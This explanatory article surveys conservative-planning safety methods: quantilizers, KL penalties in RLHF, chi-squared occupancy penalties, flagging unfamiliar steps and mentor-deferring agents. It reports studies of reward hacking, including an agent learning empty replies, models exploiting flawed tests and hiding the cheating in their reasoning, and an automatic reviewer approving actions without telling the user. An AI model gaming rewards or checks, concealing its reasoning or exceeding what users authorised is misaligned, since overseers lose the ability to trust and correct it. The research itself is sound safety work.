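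MIRI illustrates this with a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by spreading another fatal illness. If γ makes that plan extremely improbable, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if it scores very well. MIRI makes a similar point about a system that hands its task to a powerful optimiser. Taylor's quantilizer avoids this if γ gives such delegation a very low probability. But people now routinely hand work to AI agents, so a base distribution that reflects current habits would include a lot of delegation.

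Ordinary human behaviour also includes harmful acts, such as burglary and, in 1960, burning leaded petrol. If a quantilizer had sampled from what motorists did then, the bound would have allowed even more harm than the motorists were causing. Sampling only from approved plans would have excluded burglary but not leaded petrol, which was accepted at the time.

Jermyn suggested getting the base distribution from a language model trained on human writing. The designers would ask the model how a good person would carry out the task and sample many answers. The limit of 1/q applies to the distribution the model actually produces, which may differ from what good people would do. For instance, the model may imitate someone who wrongly thinks he is good. If the designers instead ask how an extremely capable person would do the task, the model might imitate a biologist whose invention does a lot of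 good but also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

Jermyn thought that lowering q makes this worse. A search through more answers reaches less probable characters, and one of them might be a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. He concluded that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. One commenter replied that Taylor wanted quantilizers to be safer than systems built without such a model, not safer than the model itself. The commenter also thought that unsafe training data were a bigger problem than the loss of safety from filtering.

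### When good plans are rare

Even with a fairly safe base distribution, a quantilizer needs good plans to be common enough. Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 solves a problem, one in a million is disastrous, and the objective gives both the same top score. The top-scoring plans then include 1,000 solutions for every disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 samples from these plans, so it almost always finds a solution and has about a one in 1,000 risk of disaster.

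Now suppose the problem is so hard that only one ordinary plan in a billion solves it. The best-scoring plans then include 1,000 disasters for every solution, whatever the value of q. The system mostly returns useless plans when q is large and disasters when q is small. The quantilizer could still succeed if the objective ranked the solutions above the disasters, but it would need around a billion draws to find a solution.

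### Hidden benefits

The bound also relies on hidden harm never being negative. Suppose half of all cooks wash their hands, which takes a minute, and the objective rewards only speed. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then picks only plans without washing. If washing has a hidden benefit of 10 points and not washing has a hidden harm of 10, the average hidden harm among ordinary plans is zero. The bound is twice that average, so it is also zero, but the quantilizer does 10 points of hidden harm every time.

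The designers can repair the calculation by measuring cost from the best case. Washing then has a cost of 0 and not washing has a cost of 20, so the average among ordinary plans is 10 and the bound is 20, which equals the quantilizer's cost. This repair needs a known limit on how beneficial a plan can be. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

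Carey considered unlimited benefits and harms the realistic assumption for a task with effects far into the future. He thought a quantilizer might still suit narrower tasks where doing slightly better than a human demonstrator is enough, and he left it to experiments to show whether any important tasks are like this.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games. In each, the system's score differed from what the designer wanted.

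| Game | What the designer wanted | What the score rewarded | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finishing line quickly | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Stay up and move forward | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

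The base distributions came from human play, with 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by score and trained a network to imitate the best fraction. He compared these networks with an optimiser and with a network trained to imitate all the attempts.

By the designer's standard, the quantilizers did better than the optimiser in all three games. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. A quantilizer did substantially better than imitation only in Hopper, and it needed q = 0.01, which left it with about 38 attempts to learn from. These results did not match the theory, whose guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, the one game where hidden benefits were impossible.

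Carey named two likely sources of error. The system had only a sample of the base distribution of human play, and the networks imitated that sample imperfectly. Both would affect a conservative planner that learned from records of approved plans. Because the games had no rare disasters, the experiments could not test how well a quantilizer avoids them.

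## Penalising departures from an ordinary policy

A quantilizer limits how much more probable any single plan can become. Developers of language models have mostly used a looser method, which lets the model depart from ordinary behaviour but lowers its score when it does. Of the methods close to conservative planning, this one has had the most practical use.

### Reward minus a penalty

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible next token a probability, based on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training with this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning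 from human feedback (RLHF).

Reward models make mistakes, and training can exploit them. Reward hacking means scoring well in ways the designers didn't intend. To limit it, developers usually add a penalty. In the form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over prompts, of:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is often a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, when it had already learned from example answers. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence adds up a term for every possible answer y:

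KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The KL divergence of the new policy π from the reference policy π_ref is 0 if the two are identical, and infinite if π ever gives an answer that has zero probability under π_ref. It is measured in nats. In practice, the training program estimates it from the model's answers by subtracting each token's log-probability under π_ref from its log-probability under π.

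The best policy under this formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this to the burrito plans from the quantilizer example.

| Plan | Score | Ordinary probability | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a burrito from the neighbour's kitchen | 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% | 58% |
| Buy one from the restaurant next door | 9 | 4% | 8% | 48% | 42% |
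| Cook with fresh beans | 7 | 20% | 26% | 32% | 0.1% |
| Cook with tinned beans | 5 | 75.9% | 66% | 17% | 0% |

The system behaves much as people do when the penalty is heavy, but steals more than half the time when it is light. By comparison, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would steal only 1% of the time.

### What one strange step costs

Suppose an AI agent is handling a customer's complaint, and the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of emailing the customer's file to a stranger. A new policy always sends the file at that point and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. If the reference probability were one in a billion, the divergence would rise only to about 20.7 nats.

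In a long transcript, the penalty for sending the file can easily be a small part of the total. If training has changed the model's style enough to add a penalty of 0.01 nats per token, a transcript of 10,000 tokens already has a penalty of 100 nats. Sending the file raises that total by 14%, or an average of 0.0014 nats per token.

Whether the one-in-a-million step is worthwhile depends on β. The penalty is 1.38 points of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.014 at β = 0.001. *Euston* (2026) describes training a model to judge mathematical statements with a weight of 0.001 and a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If the penalty were added up over the whole answer, the step would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 1.4 percentage points. *Euston* acknowledges that such a low weight gives the model substantial freedom to move away from the reference.

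Because the KL divergence is an average, a policy can stay within a strict limit on it and still make one kind of bad act much more likely. With a limit of 1 nat, a disaster that happens once in a million times under the reference policy could happen about 9.5% of the time under the new one. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 also departs from its base distribution by about 1 nat, but it can't raise the risk above 2.7 in a million.

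### A reference that has to guess

The reference, which has so far stood for ordinary behaviour, is a model that has learned to imitate people, and it may give some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can make the penalty unreliable for a highly capable system.

Suppose a trusted clerk would never send out a customer's file, but the imitator was trained on too little of the clerk's behaviour and still gives that action some probability. A new policy that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the clerk. Training makes the imitator likely to do what the clerk does, but it doesn't guarantee that the imitator is unlikely enough to do what the clerk avoids.

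Cohen and colleagues analysed an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the person, gives shorter programs more weight, and reduces the weight of programs that predict badly. Their argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted the person well.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some new event occurs, such as the first power cut on a Sunday, and from then on chooses whatever earns the most reward.
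3. Until that event, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first over the second.
4. The second program is longer only by the code for the event, the objective and the search. If that takes 20 extra bits, the second program keeps at least 1/2^20, or about one-millionth, of the first one's weight.

A policy can therefore switch to maximising reward after the power cut for a one-time penalty of about 13.9 nats, however long it continues. The 20 bits are only an illustration. With 1,000 bits the penalty would be 693 nats, but it would still apply only once.

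They prove that after any unprecedented event, some policy comes close to the best possible score while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator under a fixed limit. That limit depends mainly on how simple the event and the objective are to describe, and not on how safely the person behaved or how long the policy runs.

More data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compared this to companies developing self-driving cars, which have enormous datasets but still meet road conditions that nobody has recorded.

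### The silent teacher

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. The agent earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive.

They first tried a constant penalty per token but couldn't find a workable weight, because either the reward outweighed the penalty or the agent learned nothing. They then gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

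The agent learned to send empty messages, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Once both sides were sending empty messages, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the agent used most of its budget on the first few empty turns and almost none on later ones. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more turns and so more rewards.

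When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed close to Mixtral but moved much further from the people Mixtral imitates.

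They also lengthened the conversations without raising the total divergence budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Silence remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. They advised developers to watch the total divergence, because the average per token can fall while behaviour gets worse.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a policy can incur a penalty once for entering an unusual pattern and then continue with little further penalty. The pattern in the experiment was silence, which was simple and scored well but wasn't dangerous. The theorem's policy is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence was simple for reasons other than its high score.

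Cohen and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic reference policy. For each action, it uses the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person. If three hypotheses give the teacher's silence probabilities of 1%, 0.01% and 0, the reference gives it 0, and any policy that falls silent receives an infinite penalty. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, staying close to this reference is at least as strict as staying close to the person. The hypotheses often differ, so the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

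The new principle is, in short, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody has found a practical way to compute the reference policy this requires for a large language model, so the proposal is untested. It could also prevent a system from using good methods that no person would have thought of.

A different measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Cohen and colleagues considered total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. They proved that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximise the flawed objective, even when the reference is the trusted person. Limiting KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability.

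### Rare answers with enormous scores

Even with a perfect reference, errors in the reward are a second weakness. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. They showed that much depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large values are rare but not negligible.

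Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy copies the reference nearly all the time but occasionally gives an answer whose error is from the far end of this distribution.

| Error above | Probability under the reference | Probability under the new policy | Contribution to the average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | At least 10 | 0.082 nats |
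| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | At least 10 | 0.00015 nats |

Kwa and colleagues proved that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. The further into the tail the policy goes, the less divergence it needs for the same average reward. Almost all of its answers still match the reference policy's, so their true value need not improve at all. Kwa and colleagues called this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

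If the errors have light tails, such policies don't exist. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and there is no upper limit on how good an answer can be, the best policy's true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and also searched for strings with very high rewards. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. If a policy produced their highest-scoring string 1% of the time, it would depart from the ordinary policy by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

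That is reassuring about those two reward models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The other condition probably fails. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had earlier found that as a policy moves away from its reference, true quality first rises and then falls. Kwa and colleagues suspected that this happens because errors and quality are related, with larger errors tending to occur in worse answers. They concluded that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

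Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed problem by capping the reward. That wouldn't have helped with the silent teacher, whose rewards already ran only from 0 to 1. Limiting the reward at both ends is also a problem where extreme results matter. A trading system trained this way, for example, would get the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a smaller one that already earns the minimum.

### Ordinary actions that lead somewhere else

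Departures can also be too small to notice one at a time. A robot patrolling a long corridor might step left or right with equal probability under the ordinary policy, and step left 52% of the time under a new one. The KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats per step. But after 10,000 steps, the new policy takes the robot an average of 400 steps to the left, while the ordinary policy would take it that far left only about once in 30,000 patrols. A staircase 400 steps to the left would be a much greater hazard under the new policy.

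Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same problem in a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes. The reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the ordinary policy took similar actions, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

They proposed comparing the policies' occupancy measures instead, as Kosoy's quantilal control does. These measures can cover states alone or state-action pairs. An ordinary insulin policy rarely leaves patients with dangerous glucose levels, so a policy that often does has a very different occupancy measure, even if its doses are similar.

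Laidlaw and colleagues also replaced KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which gives a much larger penalty for visiting states that the ordinary policy rarely visits. If the ordinary policy spends one-millionth of its time in a state and the new policy spends 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

Their definition of reward hacking has two parts. First, the designers' reward must correlate with the true reward under an ordinary policy, since otherwise it was never a reasonable stand-in. Second, the trained policy must score lower on the true reward than the ordinary policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, the designers might reward high average speed, which usually means shorter journeys. The trained cars blocked a motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never got anywhere.

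If r is the correlation under the ordinary policy, the recommended objective is:

designers' reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the designers' reward under the ordinary policy. For r = 0.8, the penalty is 0.6σ√χ². If a new policy raises the designers' reward by one standard deviation at χ² = 1, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² were 100, the designers' reward would have to rise by more than six standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. But designers can't measure the true reward directly, so they must estimate r.

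Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, and in RLHF. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Ordinary policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
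| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as for actions |

Without a penalty, training made every policy worse than the ordinary one. Penalties on actions prevented most of that damage, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations they did not really improve on the ordinary policy. Penalties that compared states and actions together did better than penalties on actions in all four environments where the two methods differ. Penalties that compared only states were less reliable, and in traffic the chi-squared version scored −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions.

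These figures overstate how well every method would do in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight. Staying close to ordinary behaviour also reduced the reward that policies could achieve. In the pandemic simulation, a policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65, far above any penalised policy.

Occupancy measures are also harder to use. A program can calculate how probable an action is under each policy, but not how often each policy visits a state. Laidlaw and colleagues trained another network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart and estimated the divergence from its output. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so developers gain nothing from the extra work. The researchers expected the difference to matter once language models held long conversations and used tools, as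 they now do.

### Weaker penalties and missing ones

Since 2025, developers have disagreed about whether to keep the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the teams behind the models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks that fixed rules can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The penalty slows training and may not improve the results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute wrote in June 2026 that DeepSeek and Kimi keep a penalty of this kind, the designers of the training method DAPO advise against one, and companies with closed models don't publish what they do.

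One objection, noted in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), is that the usual form of the penalty, as designed, holds a model to the answers its reference already favours and so restricts exploration. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) gives another objection, that training methods already clip each update, which limits how much a single round of training can change the model. But clipping is a poor substitute as a safeguard because it compares the model with its own recent version, so a long series of small updates can still carry the model far from where it began.

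*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) offers some evidence for keeping a penalty. On tasks with sparse rewards, errors rose during training instead of falling when the KL penalty was removed from a standard method. But that penalty also compared the model with a recent version of itself, so the result concerns stable training rather than resemblance to ordinary behaviour.

The evidence that the usual penalty stops reward hacking in language models is weak. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training a model to please one AI judge and then scoring it with a stronger one. The model hacked the first judge in a similar way at all five penalty weights tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

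In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on difficult programming problems whose tests had flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers described the flaws to the models and told the models not to exploit them. They tried penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and every model learned to exploit the flaws at most of these weights. The penalty may have had little chance of working here, because a model that has just read how to cheat probably gives cheating a much higher probability than one in a million. In their June follow-up, Golechha and colleagues also found that models trained with the penalty were more likely to cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

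Some researchers are therefore trying other remedies. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the answer greatly changes the score. They penalise the size of the training gradient to steer the model towards flatter regions, and this beat a KL penalty in their experiments. The model can move far from its reference if the reward stays reliable there, though their theory doesn't rule out regions that are flat but wrong. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still use a form of resemblance, but they apply it to changes in the model's parameters. They restrict these changes to directions found in clean training runs, which delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematical reasoning.

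Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, returned to listing bad behaviours, an approach that Yudkowsky thought would always miss some. Their list grows during training, as a language model regularly reads the answers, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a penalty for each. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training could then continue for longer before quality declined. The method suits habits that recur and do no harm during training. It offers much less protection against an action that a system takes only once, after training has ended.

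### Averages and single steps

In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, penalising departures from an ordinary policy worked much better than no restraint. The failures arise mostly because the penalty adds up departures of every kind. It counted the silent teacher's single spacing in nats, just as it counted the silence, although only the silence was rude. A model that adopts a new spelling or a more formal tone can receive a larger penalty than one that emails a customer's file to a stranger. A designer who raises β to prevent the email also suppresses the harmless changes, which is one of the drawbacks developers find in the penalty.

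A limit on each step would treat the email differently. Its penalty of 13.8 nats stands out because most tokens in the transcript have penalties near zero, and that penalty doesn't shrink as the transcript grows. But the limit has to apply to whole actions. If the email address consists of six tokens, each with a probability of one in ten under the reference, the whole address has a probability of one in a million, yet no token's penalty exceeds 2.3 nats.

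Even a good check on actions would miss the patrolling robot, because it ends up at the staircase without ever taking an unusual step. Catching it requires comparing states. Neither check would help where the reference mispredicts what people do, as Mixtral apparently did with teachers, because the strange step would then look fairly ordinary.

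## Flagging unfamiliar steps and asking a person

In the flagging version of Yudkowsky's proposal, a system that finds a strange step in a long plan asks a person before acting.

### From the flag to the answer

Suppose a building's maintenance system has to clear a blocked kitchen drain. Approved plans use a plunger. The best-scoring plan mixes two cleaning products that no approved plan combines. Arbital gives no detailed procedure for flagging such a step, but a complete one would go roughly like this:

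1. The system compares each step with the steps that people have approved for the same purpose, using some measure of distance.
2. It flags a step if even the nearest approved one is further away than a set threshold.
3. It explains what the flagged step does, why the plan needs it, and what the best plan without it would be.
4. It waits. If nobody answers, it uses the plan without the step or does nothing.
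5. It records the answer along with the purpose and the conditions, so that it doesn't have to ask the same question again.

A system should flag all the unfamiliar steps in its plan before it starts, if it can. If it asks only after it has taken a pipe apart, for example, it can't safely wait until Monday for a reply.

Some products do not reliably wait for a person's approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Anthropic's chatbot Claude was set to "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer sometimes made the decision without notifying the user. In one case it approved creating an email draft. The draft did no harm, but the user had chosen a setting that implied a person would decide.

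A system that records a person's answer also has to determine how much one "yes" covers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the actions of Claude Code, its programming agent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. If a system records answers too broadly, each accepted exception adds more to the approved set than the person intended.

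Arbital also considers flagging some steps that pass the ordinary test. Suppose a plan involves buying from an approved supplier that is the only one of 500 that never checks its invoices. The system's search may have picked this supplier for that reason, so the system should flag the step. The difficulty is that every planned step is special in at least one way, since the system planned it.

### Learners that can say "I don't know"

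Asking works only if the system can tell what it doesn't know. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) makes this a formal requirement. For each input it receives, one at a time, the learner must either give an answer or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be within a set margin of the truth, and there is a limit on how often it may say "I don't know". Most learners may make mistakes as long as the mistakes become rare, but this one must avoid them from the start by saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. A commenter on Arbital thought that machine learning researchers would interpret conservative concepts in roughly this way until someone offered a more concrete proposal.

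Suppose such a learner starts with the four rules from the earlier number example: odd numbers, odd numbers from 3 to 19, primes from 3 to 19, and the list of 3, 5, 13 and 19. The learner answers only when all the remaining rules give the same answer. All four exclude 40, so it says no. Only the list excludes 7, so the learner asks, and a "yes" eliminates the list. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so the learner never needs more than three.

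The limit can be much higher. If exactly one of a million recipes is poisonous and nothing else distinguishes it, there are a million possible rules. Each harmless recipe eliminates only one of them, so the learner may need 999,999 questions. The learner can also be wrong without asking if the true rule is missing from its list. For example, if the person is thinking of all prime numbers, 2 belongs, but all four rules exclude it, so the learner says no without asking.

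### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that has to act as well as classify. The agent has a large set of world models, each a program that predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after any series of actions. A model gains weight when it predicts well.

Before acting, the agent selects models, starting with the highest-weighted, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It rates each policy by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, then chooses the policy with the highest rating. The figures below are invented.

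| World model | Weight | Reward for mixing the products | Reward for using the plunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing clears the drain | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mixing releases poisonous gas | 0.07 | 0 | 0.6 |
| The plunger cracks the old pipe | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

At β = 0.8, the agent considers only the model in which mixing works, and it mixes the products. At β = 0.95, it also considers the model in which mixing produces gas. Mixing is now rated 0 and the plunger is rated 0.6, so the agent uses the plunger. At β = 0.99, it also considers the model in which the pipe is cracked, and the plunger's rating drops to 0.1.

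An agent this pessimistic would learn little by itself, so it can defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. To decide whether to defer, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if this reward exceeds its own best rating by more than a random margin, or if that rating is zero. For example, suppose β = 0.99 and the agent draws the world where mixing works and a mentor who uses the plunger. The mentor would get 0.6 and the agent's rating is 0.1, so the agent defers if the margin is below 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the agent defers on 25% of such draws.

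Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls towards zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the one to cause such an event for the first time. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take the true model of the world and an event that has never happened, such as a flood in the basement.
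2. Make a copy of the model that is identical until the flood, after which the reward is zero forever.
3. Until there is a flood, the two models predict equally well, so the copy keeps a fixed fraction of the true model's weight.
4. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers. Any policy that floods the basement then has a rating of zero, so the agent chooses another policy or defers to the mentor.

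The 2024 argument against KL penalties used a similar pair of programs. The program that no data could rule out was an imitator that might turn reckless in that argument, whereas here it serves as a warning.

The designers don't have to describe the flood or even think of it, as long as a program could detect it from the agent's history within a set computing limit. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. The probability that it causes the flood is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the true model's initial weight and c is the copy's weight as a fraction of that. If w is one in a thousand and c is one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1. The agent then has to plan for some very unlikely worlds, including ones where harmless actions end in disaster. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a while, which would raise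 the true model's weight.

The theorem applies equally to harmless events that have never happened, such as the first use of a new kind of mop. It also assumes that the true model is in the set. The agent is idealized, because nobody can compute the weights except for very simple sets of models.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much as the other. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

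### Advice that carries over

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, used distance instead of a set of world models, which makes their agent more like the flagging procedure. In each situation, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. This advice is the agent's only feedback, since it never observes how close it came to disaster.

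The main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations s and s′:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If L, the limit on added risk per unit of distance, is 0.01 per millimetre, applying a doctor's advice about the smaller spot to the larger one adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, that limit fails for a distance based on size alone, and the measure has to treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent doesn't need a complete theory of what is dangerous, but its distance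 measure has to reflect danger, as a measure of distance between plans must.

The agent starts with the action that an ordinary learning method suggests. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If the distance between that situation and the current one exceeds a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, follows the mentor's example and stores it. The agent can therefore ask for help even when the current situation closely resembles many earlier ones, if the mentor acted differently in them.

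Local generalisation alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks more and more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. In their proof, the possible situations fall into many small ranges, each with its own correct action. An agent that asks about one range learns nothing about the others, so it has to guess in most of them. The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn.

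With that assumption, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. In the 2025 bounds, both shrink roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only the trend.

| Features | Share of steps with a question, T = 10,000 | Share of steps with a question, T = 1,000,000 |
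|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |

With ten features, halving the share takes about four million times as many steps. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. The threshold also has to be stricter for longer runs, because small risks add up. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must earn a reward as well as avoid disaster, in worlds where some moves can't be undone.

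All of this is relative to the mentor. If no mentor can do a job with almost no risk, Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to use AI for it.

In both lines of work, the mentor demonstrates an action and doesn't have to judge the agent's idea. A caretaker asked about the drain can pick up the plunger without knowing any chemistry, but someone answering a flag has to decide whether the mixture is safe. The theorems therefore apply to a system that asks what the mentor would do, not to one that asks for approval of its own proposed action.

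### Two hundred questions

Suppose a system takes 10,000 steps, one of which is dangerous. Its familiarity test flags 90% of dangerous steps and 2% of harmless ones, and it asks a person about each flagged step. The expected number of questions is 0.02 × 9,999 + 0.9 × 1, or about 201. On average, 0.9 of these are about the dangerous step, which is about one question in 223.

The proportion is this low because dangerous steps are rare. Even if the test caught every dangerous step, the proportion would still be about one in 200. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but it usually means missing more dangerous steps. Anthropic's published results for its automatic check show this trade-off. A quick first stage stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The full check stopped 0.4% of the ordinary actions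 but missed 17% of the unauthorised ones. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the full check would raise about 41 alarms per 10,000 actions, and about one alarm in 49 would be for a dangerous action. However, this check looks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, and a test that looks only for unfamiliar ones might do worse.

### How people answer repeated prompts

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figures, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. People could approve this often without being careless. In the example with 201 questions, someone who judged every question perfectly would approve more than 99% of them.

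In a more direct experiment from the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. During each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. They rejected about 17% of those shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company ran the study to support its decision to make that check the default, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. But the testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which might have made them more careful than usual.

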